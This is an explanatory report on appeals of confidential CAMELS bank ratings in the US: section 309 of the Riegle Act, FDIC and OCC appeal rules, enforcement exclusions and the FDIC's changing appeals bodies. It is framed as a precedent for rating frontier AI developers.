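# Appeals and due process for contested supervisory ratings of banks, and what they suggest for rating AI developers

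## Bank ratings and the legal right to contest them

Federal agencies in the United States regularly examine banks and rate each one's soundness from 1 to 5. The ratings are confidential, but they affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance, which lines of business its owners may enter and how likely the agency is to take legal action against it. Since 1994, federal law has required each agency to let a bank appeal its ratings to another official inside the same agency. Few banks appeal, and those that do usually lose. The system is also a precedent for deciding what right of review the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers) should have if a regulator gave them confidential ratings with real consequences.

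### Who examines banks, and how

Which agency examines a bank depends on the bank's charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. It supervised 1,040 institutions in 2024, according to *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), its proposal to rewrite its own appeal rules. A state-chartered bank has both a state regulator and a federal one, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. The FDIC also insures deposits at banks of every kind, and the Federal Reserve also supervises the companies that own banks. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are cooperatives owned by their depositors.

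Examiners, the agency employees who inspect a bank and propose its ratings, normally examine each bank fully on site once a year. Small banks that are healthy and well managed can go 18 months between examinations. *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026) reports an official estimate that up to 188 more community banks may qualify for the longer cycle under a new housing law.

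One disagreement about a group of loans can affect several of a bank's ratings. Hill (2015) gives an example in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong*, the first detailed study of bank appeals. Examiners read a bank's loan files to decide whether it has labelled the risky loans correctly and set aside enough money against them. If they find that too large a share of the loans is troubled, they may rate the bank's assets 3, 4 or 5. They may then lower the rating for management, which is responsible for managing risk, and after that the rating for the bank as a whole.

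The conclusions go into a report of examination, the confidential document that gives the bank its ratings and the examiners' findings. Some of those findings are "matters requiring attention", in which examiners tell the bank to correct a practice. Examiners also make specialised reviews of areas such as information technology, consumer protection and money-laundering controls, and the results can affect the main ratings.

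### The CAMELS scale

All four agencies use one rating system. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body on which they all sit, introduced it in 1979 and revised it in 1996. Its usual name, CAMELS, comes from the six things examiners score: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. These are the component ratings. The bank also receives a composite rating for its overall condition. On both, 1 is the best score and 5 the worst. The composite definitions that the FFIEC (1996) adopted come to roughly this:

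| Composite | Condition of the bank | Response of the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with only minor weaknesses | No cause for concern |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that the board is able and willing to correct | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Weaknesses from moderate to severe, but failure unlikely | More than normal supervision, perhaps with formal or informal enforcement action |
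| 4 | Unsafe and unsound practices or conditions, with failure a distinct possibility | Formal enforcement action in most cases |
| 5 | Problems beyond management's control, with failure highly probable | Ongoing attention; the bank needs outside help at once |

A formal enforcement action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine, is legally binding. An informal one, such as a memorandum of understanding, is a commitment by the bank that nobody can legally enforce.

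Examiners may give some components more weight than others in the composite, which is not an average of them, and under the 1996 text they must give management "special consideration". The agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 for a proposal that the FFIEC (2026) published in May, and their results suggested that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. The FFIEC (2026) settled on a revised system on 4 December, but can only recommend that its members adopt it. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reported that OCC examiners will keep applying the existing version until the agency adopts its own changes.

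### What a fall from 2 to 3 costs

A hypothetical community bank has a 2 on every component and a 2 overall. It has been growing quickly in commercial property lending. At the next examination, its capital, earnings and loan losses look about the same, but the examiners find that internal audits are running late and that management has been slow to act on two earlier criticisms. They lower both the management rating and the composite rating to 3.

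Five 2s and a 3 average about 2.2, so averaging alone would have left the composite rating unchanged. The bank can contest the management rating and the composite separately. Under the 1996 definitions, a 2 for management allows for minor weaknesses that are not material to the bank's safety and that the bank is already addressing, while a 3 means that risk management is less than satisfactory. Late audits could fit either definition. Even if the examiners are right about management, the overall downgrade does not follow automatically, because a bank can have a composite of 2 with a component as low as 3. Reasonable examiners could differ on both points, which is a large part of the case for having someone else review the ratings.

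It is worth the bank's while to argue, because the step from 2 to 3 changes its position in several ways at once. Deposit insurance is the most direct. The FDIC takes ratings into account when it sets the premium a bank pays, so a downgrade can raise the bill. (Credit unions escape this one: as Hill notes, their premiums depend on the volume of insured shares and not on the rating.)

A poor rating can also limit what the bank and its owners may do. *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog note by a lawyer urging banks to appeal more often, explains the rule for financial holding companies, which are bank owners allowed to do a wider range of financial business. The company and every bank it owns must be "well managed". If one of the banks falls into less-than-satisfactory condition, the Federal Reserve requires the company to sign an agreement under which it needs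 prior written approval for new activities. A 3 at one subsidiary can therefore delay the plans of the whole group. Our imaginary bank would also have trouble keeping the longer, 18-month examination cycle, which is for well-managed banks. Hill adds that a regulator may respond to a poor composite by moving the bank into a lower capital category, which can stop it taking deposits through brokers and restrict its growth.

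Enforcement is probably the largest risk. The regulator's response to a composite rating of 2 is informal, but at 3 a formal action becomes a real possibility, and Hill describes such actions as common against banks rated 3 or worse. She cites a trade newsletter's 2010 estimate that an enforcement order costs a bank with $100 million in assets between $750,000 and $1 million in consultants, lawyers and higher insurance premiums. For a bank that earns 1 percent a year on its assets, that is most or all of a year's profit. The estimate is old and comes from a publication that sells advice to banks, so it is only a rough guide to the cost. Under Federal Reserve guidance, a large number of open findings classed as matters requiring attention may itself justify enforcement.

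Downgrades also seem to change how banks behave. The FFIEC's May proposal cites 2017 research by Kupiec and colleagues, which found that downgraded banks had substantially lower loan growth than others. The researchers tried to control for other factors, but downgraded banks often have their own reasons to lend less, and it is hard to separate those completely from the effect of the downgrade.

Still, the ratings are not arbitrary. The same proposal cites a 2025 study by Correia and colleagues, which found that supervisory ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. Examiners learn things on site that are not in the accounts. An appeal system that overturned sound ratings would lose some of that knowledge and leave weak banks uncorrected for longer. But Hill points out that mistaken ratings also harm the regulator, because they divert examiners and managers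 from more serious problems and damage the agency's credibility.

### Why the bank cannot take its case to the public

A bank that thinks its rating is unfair mostly cannot complain to the newspapers or to its representative in Congress, as other companies usually can when they think a regulator has treated them unfairly. Ratings, examination reports and related material are confidential supervisory information, which a bank may not disclose without permission. The report remains the regulator's property even in the bank's own files, and disclosing it can bring administrative and criminal penalties.

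The agencies have applied the confidentiality rule to people who were only trying to complain. Hill describes a 1999 case in which a bank sent copies of its rating appeal to members of Congress and to the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. An FDIC appeals committee upheld the examiners' finding that this broke the confidentiality rules. In another case, reported in 2012, the NCUA barred a credit union director from the industry for making a rating public.

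Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a poor rating, such as a 4, could start a run on the bank. But secrecy also removes outside pressure that might otherwise correct a mistake. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS reform arrives* (2026), a law-firm commentary, argues that the standards behind the ratings matter even more because banks generally cannot challenge their ratings in public.

The FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve began disclosing component ratings to banks in examination reports only at the end of 1996, on the FFIEC's recommendation. Congress had created the right to appeal two years earlier. Before the change, a bank like the one above might have learned of its composite 3 without being able to see the management rating behind it.

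### The OCC's experiment of 1993

The right to appeal began as one agency's policy. Many banks that survived the failures of the 1980s complained about how examiners had treated them, and some of their executives served on Bill Clinton's transition team after the 1992 election. Samuel Golden, an OCC examiner, later told Hill that these bankers had asked for a way to take disagreements to someone other than "the fox in the henhouse". The FDIC had announced an informal policy in early 1992, but it promised little more than that the head of supervision would try in good faith to resolve written complaints.

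In June 1993 Eugene Ludwig, the new Comptroller of the Currency, went further by setting up an ombudsman's office outside the examination function. Golden ran it and reported directly to Ludwig. The office was in Houston, in part to make it look objective. To appeal, a bank wrote to Golden explaining what it thought the examiners had got wrong, and he asked the examiners for a written response. He or his staff then nearly always visited the bank. Golden made a fresh decision, which bound both sides and could be harsher or more lenient than the original.

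By his own account, many appeals came in at first. State-chartered banks then asked why national banks had an appeals process when they did not. Congress responded in the Riegle Community Development and Regulatory Improvement Act of 1994 by requiring every agency to have one. The OCC's 2026 proposal confirms that Congress based the requirements on the 1993 process and that the OCC needed only minor changes to comply.

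### Section 309, clause by clause

Section 309(a) of the Riegle Act (12 U.S.C. § 4806(a)) gave the banking agencies and the NCUA 180 days from 23 September 1994 to establish an "independent intra-agency appellate process". The FDIC's board adopted its version on 21 March 1995, one day before the deadline. The process must allow appeals against "material supervisory determinations", which include examination ratings and other significant findings, with some exceptions. Section 309 covers only those agencies, so it does not apply to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 and which also examines banks. Hill found that the Bureau had voluntarily set up an appeal process but warned that the process gave nobody any enforceable rights.

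Subsection (b) requires each agency to ensure that appeals are heard and decided "expeditiously", but Congress set no deadline and no penalty for delay. The agency must also ensure that "appropriate safeguards" protect the bank from retaliation by examiners, though here too the agency decides what is appropriate. The subsection does not mention retaliation by the more senior officials who may have approved the rating.

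Subsection (c) required the agencies to publish their proposed procedures and take public comments. Subsection (d) requires each agency to appoint an ombudsman, who acts as a liaison for anyone with a problem arising from the agency's regulatory work and must ensure that safeguards exist to encourage people to come forward and to keep their complaints confidential. This office is weaker than the one Golden held, because he decided appeals, while the statute only requires the ombudsman to help with complaints. Each agency may choose to give its ombudsman more power.

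Subsection (e) called for testing mediation and similar methods, but only in disputes where the agency agreed to take part. Subsection (g) preserves the agencies' authority to take enforcement or supervisory action, so Congress did not intend an appeal to prevent the regulator from acting.

### What "independent" means

The key word is "independent", which subsection (f) defines narrowly, by reporting line alone. The reviewer must be "an agency official who does not directly or indirectly report to" the official who made the determination.

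Section 309's definition of an independent reviewer rules out the most obvious abuse, because an examiner's subordinate cannot hear an appeal against the examiner. But read literally, it allows the examiner's superior to hear the appeal, since the superior does not report to the examiner. It also allows a colleague who answers to the same boss, or someone who advised on the rating before it was issued, as long as another official formally made the decision. The definition gives the reviewer no security of tenure, so the head of an agency could appoint a reviewer and later remove them for unwelcome decisions. An agency may adopt stricter rules, and some have, but section 309 does not require it to.

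The words "agency official" also limit who can review an appeal, because Congress asked for a review inside the agency rather than by a panel of outside judges. Under the FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, adopted in 2026, the agency stays within that limit by recruiting reviewers mainly from outside and then making them part-time employees.

Section 309 does not specify how far the reviewer should defer to the examiners, which side has to prove its case or what evidence counts. It also does not suspend the rating during an appeal, require the agency to publish decisions or mention the courts. The agencies filled these gaps separately, and Hill found 20 years later that they still disagreed about which decisions a bank could appeal and what standard of review applied. They have met the same definition with quite different bodies: the OCC with a single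 ombudsman, the Federal Reserve with panels of staff from other regional Reserve Banks, and the FDIC with a committee of its own board members and senior officials.

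## Which decisions can be appealed, and when enforcement closes the route

In section 309, Congress required that a bank be able to appeal its examination ratings, the examiners' view of whether it has set aside enough against bad loans, and their classification of any loan that is significant to it. As the FDIC noted in its July 2025 proposal, Congress also barred banks from using the process to contest prompt corrective action (the mandatory measures that regulators impose as a bank's capital falls) or the appointment of a receiver or conservator to take over the bank. Congress left the rest to the agencies. The FDIC's current list of appealable decisions has 18 entries and took effect when the FDIC opened its new appeals office in August 2026.

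### What a bank may appeal

The FDIC's list of appealable decisions begins with ratings. Besides its CAMELS rating, a bank may contest the ratings of its information technology, trust business, consumer compliance, record under the Community Reinvestment Act (which concerns lending in poorer neighbourhoods) and three kinds of securities work.

A bank can appeal loan classifications only if the disputed amount exceeds 10 percent of its total capital, although it can combine several loans to exceed that threshold. A bank with a smaller dispute would probably have to raise it as part of a challenge to its asset rating.

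A bank may appeal a finding that it broke a law or regulation if the finding could affect its capital, earnings, freedom to operate or how closely the FDIC supervises it. It can accept that the violation happened and dispute only how serious it was. It can also appeal matters requiring attention and decisions about how much it must repay customers under the Truth in Lending Act.

A bank can also appeal the FDIC's decision to start an informal enforcement action, and can later appeal a finding that it has not complied with one. The FDIC made the second right explicit in 2026 after a commenter asked for it, and did the same for findings about whether a bank has met the conditions attached to an approval. The commenter also wanted banks to be able to appeal on the ground that an examination was procedurally unfair. The FDIC refused because banks can already take complaints about examiners' conduct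 to the head of the responsible division or to the ombudsman.

The last entry covers any other supervisory determination with similar effects, unless an exclusion applies. Because it is so broad, most of the hard questions are about the exclusions.

### What stays outside

The OCC explains its exclusions by saying that most of the excluded decisions have another appeal process, are not yet final, or are urgent and hard to undo. Receivership is the clearest example of the last kind, because it is hard to return a bank to its owners after the receiver has sold its branches and paid off its depositors.

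A bank cannot appeal prompt corrective action measures, but under the FDIC's guidelines it can appeal the findings that led to them, such as the loan classifications that reduced its capital. Time may be a larger obstacle than this exclusion. The OCC has proposed to decide appeals within 30 days when a finding would leave a bank critically undercapitalised, but if the legal deadline for a receivership arrived first, the OCC would appoint the receiver and the appeal would lapse.

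Deposit insurance premiums have their own appeal procedure, so a bank that thinks a wrong rating has raised its premium must contest the rating and the premium calculation separately.

Banks cannot use the supervisory appeals process to contest formal enforcement actions. They contest cease-and-desist orders and fines through administrative hearings under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act.

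The OCC's list is similar, and its 2026 proposal would keep most of it. These are the main differences:

| Decision | FDIC | OCC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of a loan | Appealable if the disputed amount exceeds 10 percent of capital | Appealable for any individual loan |
| Large loan shared by several banks, which regulators review jointly | Not listed | Appealable, first to an interagency panel |
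| Referral to the Justice Department for suspected lending discrimination | Excluded, as a formal enforcement action | Appealable within 15 days |
| Refusal of a licence or application | Appealable in some cases, after the FDIC agrees to reconsider | Appealable |
| Facts behind a formal enforcement action | Depends on the legal ground for the action | Appealable until the OCC approves the action; afterwards a bank may argue only that examiners misapplied agency policy |

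The OCC would also exclude preliminary conclusions, requests for information and the scheduling of examinations.

### When the same facts support a downgrade and an enforcement action

The last row of the table is difficult because a rating and an enforcement action can rest on the same evidence. Suppose examiners find from a bank's loan files that it has been lending carelessly. They may lower its ratings, which it can appeal, and also recommend a cease-and-desist order, which it cannot. If the appeals panel may review those files, it could reject the factual basis of an order that the agency is still preparing. If the panel may not review them, the bank has to contest its rating without discussing the main reason for it.

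Section 309 protects both the right to appeal and the power to enforce, so the agencies had to decide for themselves when enforcement rules out an appeal. In July 2025, the FDIC initially proposed to keep a very wide exclusion. A bank would not be able to appeal any facts underlying a recommended or pending formal enforcement action. For this purpose, an action would begin as soon as the FDIC told the bank in writing that it was reviewing the facts to see whether enforcement was merited. The bank could still appeal a rating on other grounds, and the notice would not affect an appeal it had already filed.

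In the same document the FDIC acknowledged that, under the existing arrangement, some banks could not tell which findings they could appeal. Others had to appeal in pieces, with some findings going forward on the normal schedule and the rest waiting for a decision on enforcement. Burke, writing for the Independent Community Bankers of America, repeated both complaints in a comment letter and asked for published materials explaining the process. The FDIC also conceded that a bank appealing a downgrade often could not present the most relevant facts to the reviewers.

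Its remaining concern was settlements. Many enforcement actions end in an order the bank agrees to, so no hearing takes place. If the threat of enforcement has already closed the appeal, nobody independent of the examiners reviews the findings.

### The 2026 compromise

The final guidelines reverse the starting point. A bank may now appeal the facts behind a proposed formal action unless one of three exceptions applies, which Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026) confirms are in force:

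- The action rests on unsafe or unsound practices under section 8.
- The action rests on violations of the rules on money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions.
- The FDIC has asked the bank to sign an agreement pausing the limitation period for the action, and the bank has not signed.

The pause exists because the FDIC has only a limited time to bring some actions, and a bank could otherwise use an appeal to delay until that time ran out. Under the other two exceptions, if the FDIC relies on several legal grounds and even one of them is on the list, the bank cannot appeal any of the underlying facts.

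When none of the exceptions applies, the appeals office hears the case on an expedited schedule. The FDIC generally expects to delay its enforcement action until the appeal is over, but it has kept the option of letting both proceed at once, for example if the facts behind the enforcement action played only a small part in the downgrade. FDIC chairman Travis Hill (2026) defended the wider right to appeal in *Guidelines to Establish the Office of Supervisory Appeals* as a way to get independent review of findings that may have serious consequences for a bank.

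When one of the exceptions applies, two deadlines limit how long the FDIC can block the appeal. The FDIC has 120 days from its notice to open a formal investigation, file charges or send the bank a draft consent order, which is a proposed settlement. If the bank rejects the draft in writing, the FDIC has another 90 days to open an investigation or file charges. If the FDIC misses either deadline, the bank's appeal rights return, and the FDIC must tell the bank so within 10 days.

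These deadlines are less strict than they sound. The 120 days run from the notice or from the bank's latest submission of information, whichever is later, so a bank can postpone the deadline each time it sends more documents. The 90 days begin only when the bank rejects the draft in writing, so they never begin if the bank just keeps negotiating. The FDIC's chairperson can approve an extension of either period once staff have told the bank that they are seeking formal authority to act. Opening an investigation also meets the deadline, however long the investigation takes.

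### One bank, two notices

Suppose the community bank whose management and composite ratings fell from 2 to 3 has a state charter and is supervised by the FDIC. Besides the late audits, examiners have found that it made several commercial property loans without the appraisals that regulations require. The missing appraisals helped lower the management rating. FDIC staff think the same lapses also justify a cease-and-desist order, and they send the bank a notice on 1 March.

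In the first version, the notice relies only on the breach of the appraisal regulations. The FDIC asks the bank to agree to pause the limitation period, and the bank signs. The bank then appeals its downgrade, and the panel can consider the appraisals along with everything else behind the rating. The FDIC will probably wait for the result. If the panel restores the 2 rating, the guidelines don't stop the FDIC from seeking the order, but its lawyers would presumably think carefully first.

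In the second version, the notice describes the same missing appraisals as an unsafe or unsound practice. Unless the bank had already filed its appeal, it can no longer raise the appraisals with the panel. It may still be able to appeal the management rating over the late audits, but it could not dispute one of the main reasons for the downgrade.

Without further correspondence, the FDIC would have until 29 June to take the next step. But the bank sends more loan files on 15 April, which moves the deadline to 13 August. On 1 August the FDIC sends a draft consent order. The bank rejects it in writing on 1 September, and the FDIC now has until 30 November. If it files charges by then, the dispute over the appraisals goes to an administrative hearing. If it does nothing, the bank can bring its full appeal, nine months after the notice. If the bank had signed the draft, neither a panel nor a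 judge would have examined the finding.

The bank did the same things in both versions. The difference is the legal label in the notice, and the FDIC chooses the label.

### The argument about urgency

This is why bankers suspect that an agency could use enforcement to avoid review. An official who expects to lose an appeal has a reason to rely on one of the blocked grounds, or at least to add it to the notice. Outsiders cannot easily check how often this happens, if it happens at all, because the early correspondence is confidential. The bank can do little about this incentive except file early.

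The FDIC usually answers that the bank can defend itself at the enforcement hearing. One commenter on the 2025 proposal replied that administrative law judges defer to examiners' conclusions, whereas the appeals panel may not defer to either side. Another commenter proposed giving banks four weeks to appeal after every enforcement notice, with the enforcement action on hold until the panel decided.

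Raice and Nofziger, two lawyers who wrote to the FDIC about the proposal, focused on the extensions, warning that appeal rights could remain suspended for months or even years while a division director was supposedly "seeking" authority to act. Their firm, Pryor Cashman, argued in a summary of the letter that banks should be able to appeal once the 120 or 90 days had passed without formal action. The FDIC kept the extensions.

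It defended the blocked grounds by arguing that cases about unsafe practices or financial crime are more likely than others to need a quick response. It also wanted a clear line based on the legal authority for an action, because a case-by-case test would leave banks unsure what they could appeal.

An ordinary appeal through both levels of the FDIC can take about seven months. A weak bank can lose a lot of money in that time, and the deposit insurance fund may bear some of the loss. A rule that always paused enforcement during an appeal would attract these weak banks, whose enforcement should not be delayed.

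But urgency is a better reason for acting during an appeal than for refusing to hear one. The guidelines already let the FDIC take enforcement action while an appeal is pending, and section 8 allows a temporary cease-and-desist order when waiting for a hearing would be dangerous. The time limits also weaken the argument from urgency, since, as two commenters pointed out, a matter that can wait more than 120 days may be a good candidate for the appeals process. The remaining drawback is that two proceedings on the same facts might reach opposite answers, but the FDIC has already accepted that risk for every ground that is not on the list.

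### What the August 2026 rule changes

The most important of the blocked grounds, unsafe or unsound practice, had no definition in statute or regulation until this year. It can support a cease-and-desist order, several kinds of fine and the loss of deposit insurance. Some courts relied on a description that a regulator, John Horne, gave Congress in 1966. His description covered imprudent conduct that could lead to abnormal risk or loss, so almost any criticism of a bank's management could be made to fit it.

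On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a narrower definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, which took effect on 2 November. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2026), the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. "Likely" means more than speculative or merely possible, but the agencies declined to attach a percentage to it or to say how much harm is material.

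Harm to financial condition means harm to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, which are all of the six CAMELS components except management. Late audits can therefore still lower a management rating, but they are an unsafe practice only if they are likely to lead to material financial harm or put the insurance fund at risk. The missing appraisals are harder to judge, since the agencies give poor underwriting as an example of a practice that may qualify as unsafe.

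The change could have a large, though indirect, effect on appeals. If the FDIC can call fewer things unsafe or unsound, it can block fewer appeals on that ground. The change should matter most for small banks, because the agencies will require relatively greater harm at a simple community bank than at a large, complex one, and community banks have brought the vast majority of FDIC appeals. The change does not affect the money-laundering exception.

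Under the appeal guidelines, a written notice that the action rests on an unsafe or unsound practice blocks the appeal. The guidelines do not expressly let the panel decide whether the facts meet the new definition. The FDIC's Legal Division decides whether an issue is eligible for appeal, though it must consult the appeals office. A bank that thinks the FDIC has wrongly labeled a practice unsafe or unsound may have to wait for the enforcement hearing to argue the point.

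The rule also limits matters requiring attention to violations of banking law and imprudent practices that meet a similar test of harm. This test is easier to meet than the one for unsafe practices, because it only requires harm that examiners could reasonably expect under foreseeable conditions. In 2022, for example, they could have treated a sharp rise in interest rates as foreseeable and criticised a bank that was vulnerable to one. Examiners must base these findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and explain them to the bank, which the agencies expect will help it decide whether to appeal.

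Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes that the OCC also released its internal manual on matters requiring attention for the first time. This helps national banks because a bank appealing to the OCC must identify the standard that examiners misapplied. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

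Weaknesses that fall short of the new standard become "supervisory observations", which a bank is free to ignore. Examiners may still use the underlying information to support a rating. The OCC has proposed barring appeals of the observations themselves, so a bank would have to wait until one contributed to a downgrade and then contest the rating. The agencies had suggested that every composite rating of 3 or worse should come with a matter requiring attention or an enforcement action, but they left that out of the final rule, partly because the FFIEC was revising CAMELS. A bank can therefore still be downgraded to a 3 without any finding that it must correct.

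Critics of the rule told the agencies that poor procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that supervisors who wait until harm is likely may be too late to prevent it. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience. The OCC did acknowledge that supervisors could discover some risks later under the narrower standard, although it thought this unlikely.

### Only the rated bank may appeal

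All of these rights belong to the bank. Under the FDIC's guidelines, only insured institutions about which the agency makes supervisory determinations may appeal. The OCC's 2026 proposal would explicitly bar members of the public from appealing. It would also bar one bank from appealing a decision about another, except under the special procedure for shared loans. The proposal would extend appeal rights to uninsured trust banks and issuers of payment stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value). Individuals such as a bank's directors could appeal only informal enforcement actions against them personally.

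A depositor, competitor or consumer group that thinks a bank's rating is too lenient cannot ask for a review. In most cases they would not know the rating, though the agencies do publish Community Reinvestment Act ratings. Even when a rating is public, a neighbourhood group that disagrees with its local bank's good rating for serving poorer customers has no right of appeal.

Confidentiality partly explains this restriction, since an outsider could hardly argue about a CAMELS rating without seeing the report behind it. But it also means that reviewers hear only from banks that want a better result, so a bank rated 2 that should have received a 3, a worse rating, will not appeal.

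## The FDIC's appeals bodies and the path of an appeal

The FDIC has changed the body that hears a bank's final appeal three times in less than five years. From 1995, a committee of the agency's own leaders, the Supervision Appeals Review Committee (SARC), decided these appeals. A separate Office of Supervisory Appeals replaced it in December 2021. Five months later, the board abolished the office, which had not yet considered an appeal, and brought the committee back. The office returned in August 2026. Each time, the board at the time argued that its change would make the process more independent, though the boards meant different things by independence.

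### The committee

When the FDIC's board created SARC, it took "intra-agency" to mean that only FDIC officials could be members. The first five members, by the FDIC's later account, were the vice chairperson, the heads of the two divisions responsible for supervision and consumer compliance, the general counsel and the ombudsman. The board wanted senior people with experience and judgment. But this meant that the head of the examiners' own division would help decide a bank's appeal of its rating. The FDIC later stopped the two division heads from voting on their own divisions' cases, and in 2004 it removed them from the committee.

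The ombudsman left the appeals committee at the same time. Banks are supposed to be able to confide in the ombudsman, and they may be less willing to if the ombudsman will later rule on their appeal. The FDIC considered giving the ombudsman a non-voting seat and concluded that this would not solve the problem. But in December 2022 it created such a seat, reasoning that the conflict would be minimal without a vote.

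After 2004, SARC had three voting members. Its chair was one of the FDIC's three "inside" directors, the board members who work only for the FDIC, and each of the other two inside directors was represented by a deputy or special assistant. This easily satisfied section 309, since none of the three members reported to an examiner. But they shared responsibility for the examiners' work as a whole, and an assistant might hesitate to vote against the chair, a board member.

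In 2019 the FDIC's ombudsman held a webinar and a meeting in every region to hear what bankers thought of the appeals system. Participants wanted more independence, but also members who knew the subject. One suggestion was to add an outsider, such as a retired banking lawyer or a former regulator. Participants also saw difficulties, since an outsider would be reading confidential reports and might have conflicts of interest.

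Bankers have sometimes overstated the case against the committee. *What the FDIC can learn from the NFL’s independent review process* (Landen and Carney, 2025), an opinion piece for the American Bankers Association, compared it to a football referee reviewing his own call. The comparison fits the 1995 committee reasonably well, at least before the FDIC restricted the division heads' votes. It fits the later committee less well because the people who ran the examinations no longer sat on it. The better complaint is that the members were busy officials who worked every day with the staff whose judgments they were reviewing.

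### The first office

The FDIC, under its chairman Jelena McWilliams, proposed in August 2020 to move final appeals to a separate office. The board adopted the plan on 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration.

Every reviewer needed experience supervising or examining banks, which made retired examiners the obvious candidates. Reviewers would serve fixed terms, and current government employees could not apply. The office itself would choose three or five reviewers for each case. The FDIC had asked whether its chairperson or board should see decisions before they were issued. Most commenters thought that this would undermine the office's independence, and two warned that it could discourage banks from appealing. The board agreed not to see decisions in advance, but it kept a check by the agency's lawyers for consistency with law and policy.

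Several trade associations wanted bankers and banking lawyers to be eligible as reviewers too. The FDIC would not take people who had only industry experience, because reviewers would make final supervisory decisions on the agency's behalf. But it promised to look favourably on former supervisors who had also worked in the industry.

The vote was 3–1, and RegReport's *FDIC revises guidelines on appeals of material supervisory findings* (2021) identified the dissenter as Martin Gruenberg, a former chairman. In a dissent published by the FDIC, he argued that SARC had provided review at the most senior level and independence from both the examiners and the banking industry. He objected that the new office would let former bankers temporarily employed by the FDIC replace career examiners' judgments with their own, which he thought could have a chilling effect on examinations.

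Gruenberg said that independence from the industry was "implicit" in section 309. That is a strained reading of the statute, which defines independence only by who reports to whom. Requiring such independence makes more sense as policy, since only banks can appeal and reviewers who sympathise with them could do a lot of damage.

He also complained that the plan was vague. It did not specify where in the FDIC the office would sit, who would appoint its director, or who would choose the reviewers and check their qualifications. This was a serious omission because a chairperson who can pick the reviewers has less need to see their decisions in advance.

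### The reversal of 2022

McWilliams stepped down in early 2022 and Gruenberg returned to the chair. On 17 May the board disbanded the office, effective immediately. ICBA (2022), which represents community banks, protested that the office had been fully staffed for only six months and that ICBA members had not had a meaningful chance to use it. American Banker's *Banks don't love the FDIC's ombudsman proposal for appeals process* described the office as barely staffed and functional.

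The board's main reason was accountability. In its May notice, the FDIC argued that having a board member on the committee made the process more credible and kept responsibility for ratings with the people who run the agency. In a second notice, in December 2022, it argued that because Congress had made the board responsible for supervision, giving final decisions to people hired from outside could leave nobody properly answerable for them. The FDIC added that it had relied on a board-level committee for more than 25 years, and that the other three agencies also used full-time staff or board members.

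This is a serious argument. If a panel restored a weak bank's good rating and the bank then failed at the insurance fund's expense, a board member who had voted for that decision might have to defend it before Congress, while a part-time reviewer might already have left. But the board remained responsible after delegating its authority, because it could take that authority back, and it did. A better objection would be that abolishing the whole office is a very blunt way to correct one bad decision. Secrecy also weakens the case for the committee, because it is hard to hold a board member accountable for a decision about an unnamed bank.

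The December notice also noted that section 309 requires an "agency official" to decide. It is not clear why this counted against the office, since its reviewers were FDIC employees while they served.

The board's other reasons were practical. It doubted that the FDIC could keep finding people outside government who had enough expertise and judgment and would accept occasional, part-time work. An office without reviewers could not decide appeals "expeditiously", as Congress required, whereas the FDIC could fill a vacancy on the committee from its existing staff. Using existing staff was also cheaper, and SARC had received only 51 appeals in the 15 years before the office was established.

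The 2021 guidelines required the office to share with the bank its communications with supervisory staff. The board dropped this rule in the May notice when it restored SARC, explaining that the rule no longer suited members who had broad responsibilities in their normal jobs. In other words, the committee's members talked to supervisory staff too routinely for the rule to work. That may well have been true, but such regular contact is also a good reason to have somebody else decide appeals.

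After banks objected, the board made some concessions. From December 2022, SARC had to share the materials it considered with both sides, and the ombudsman checked that it had. BPI's *FDIC’s Proposed Changes to Supervisory Appeals System Fall Short of Progress* records that six banking trade groups still wanted a significant overhaul. One commenter argued that the board had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, by abolishing the office without first asking for comments. The FDIC replied that the law did not require it to ask, and that it had moved quickly so that no bank would file an appeal while the structure was still under review.

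### Why the office came back

After another change of leadership, the FDIC proposed in July 2025 to re-establish the office. It now argued that a standalone body would avoid perceived conflicts of interest, ensure that the people deciding appeals understood banking and supervision, and keep confidential information inside the agency. Chairman Travis Hill wanted an "independent, apolitical, and consistent" process, run by people with no other job at the FDIC.

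Better Markets (2025), an advocacy group that generally favours tougher financial regulation, criticised the plan but accepted part of this diagnosis. It agreed that SARC's members might lack direct experience of bank supervision and might not always have time for appeals.

In the proposal, the FDIC also conceded one of the 2022 board's points. The pool of candidates had been limited in 2021 because the FDIC hired only former government officials, so it would now consider former bankers and current employees of other agencies. This should make the office easier to staff, but it also makes Gruenberg's concern about the industry more pressing than it was in 2021, when every reviewer had to have worked as a supervisor.

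The FDIC received eight comment letters, nearly all supportive. The general counsel's memo to the board, *Amendments to the FDIC's Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* (Reed, 2026), recommended adopting the plan with some changes, and the board did so on 22 January 2026. The office opened on 4 August.

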